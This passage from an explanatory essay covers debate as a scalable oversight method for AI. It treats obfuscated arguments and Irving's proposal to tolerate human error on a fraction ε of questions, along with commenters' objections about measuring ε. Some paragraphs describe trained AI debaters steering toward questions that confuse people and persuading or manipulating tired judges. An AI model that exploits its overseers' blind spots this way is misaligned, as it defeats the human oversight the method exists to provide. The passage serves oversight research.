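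Debate also needs questions that can be split into parts whose answers combine into a correct answer to the whole. Buhl and colleagues point out that some truths may be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will succeed. A false conclusion may also go unnoticed if a word changes meaning between parts. Alice could argue that families should receive detailed answers because detailed answers are helpful, meaning informative, and families should receive helpful answers, meaning answers that do them good. A person who judges only one of these claims won't see that "helpful" has changed meaning.

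A further problem is the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. Buhl and colleagues hope to avoid this with a newer form of debate in which Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. That version works only if small changes in the estimates don't affect the final result, and they don't yet know how to show this.

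In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters could see information that the judges couldn't, but so far it hasn't done so reliably when debaters and judges had much the same information. Confirmation bias can also affect how judges answer whatever small question remains after the debate.

### Allowing for errors on a fraction of questions

UK AISI lists protection against systematic human error among the open problems for debate. The difficulty is that developers don't know which questions people get wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes making a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions:

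Pr(people answer x wrongly) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ.

The distribution μ specifies which questions count and how often each comes up. If ε is 0.01, people may be wrong on up to 1% of questions drawn from μ, and nobody has to know which ones.

Irving then changes the rules of debate. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may select a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. If the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the person's answer with any other. If Alice is relying on questions that people get wrong, Bob can select those questions and correct the answers.

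Bob can also overturn correct answers, so a true claim that depends on a single question may lose. Alice needs enough separate support that her claim survives any set of replacements Bob is allowed to make. With unlimited computing power on both sides, she can win exactly when an argument with that much support exists. Irving says the outcome is less clear when computing power is realistically limited.

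Bob's set would usually be too large to write down. Irving therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it whether each question that arises is in the set. Developers could sample questions from μ to check that the copy doesn't select too many. The copy would need to have worked out much of its strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

#### The questions that trained debaters ask

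The choice of μ creates a deeper problem. Developers might test people on ordinary questions and find that they get only 1% wrong. But debaters train to win, and they can win more often by steering toward questions that confuse people. If half the questions at the end of debates come from that difficult 1%, people will be wrong about half the time. Pollsters don't face this problem, because a questionnaire doesn't adapt to people's weaknesses after the pretest.

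Using ordinary questions as μ could also give Bob too much power. The strange questions that arise in debates may be such a tiny share of ordinary questions that he can select nearly all of them, and Alice could then lose even when she is right. In a comment on Irving's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai compared this to a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs, so Bob could replace every answer that matters.

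Using the debaters' own questions as μ avoids this problem. Developers can record those questions, and Bob's allowance is then a fraction of the questions people are actually asked. But developers must assume that people answer nearly all of these unusual questions correctly, and they had reason to doubt that.

#### Can anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai also asked how an experiment could verify ε, since many of the questions have no source of true answers to check people's answers against.

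Irving replied that developers have roughly two options. One is to spend more to get more accurate answers where possible, for example by giving a team of experts extra time, and compare these with the usual answers. This gives "some purchase on ε" if developers also know μ, which he admits is hard to find. The comparison should work well for mistakes caused by haste or ignorance. But if the experts share a bias with the ordinary raters, both groups will give the same wrong answer and the estimate of ε will be too low.

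Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that people make more errors when tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation pushes errors in a particular direction. An ε measured on rested people answering neutral questions could therefore be too low for people who have just read a debate between two persuasive AI systems.

Irving's other option is for developers to raise ε until debate stops producing useful work, such as progress in AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He concedes that this "isn't amazing". It would give as much protection as possible without making debate useless, but people's true error rate could still be higher than the chosen ε.
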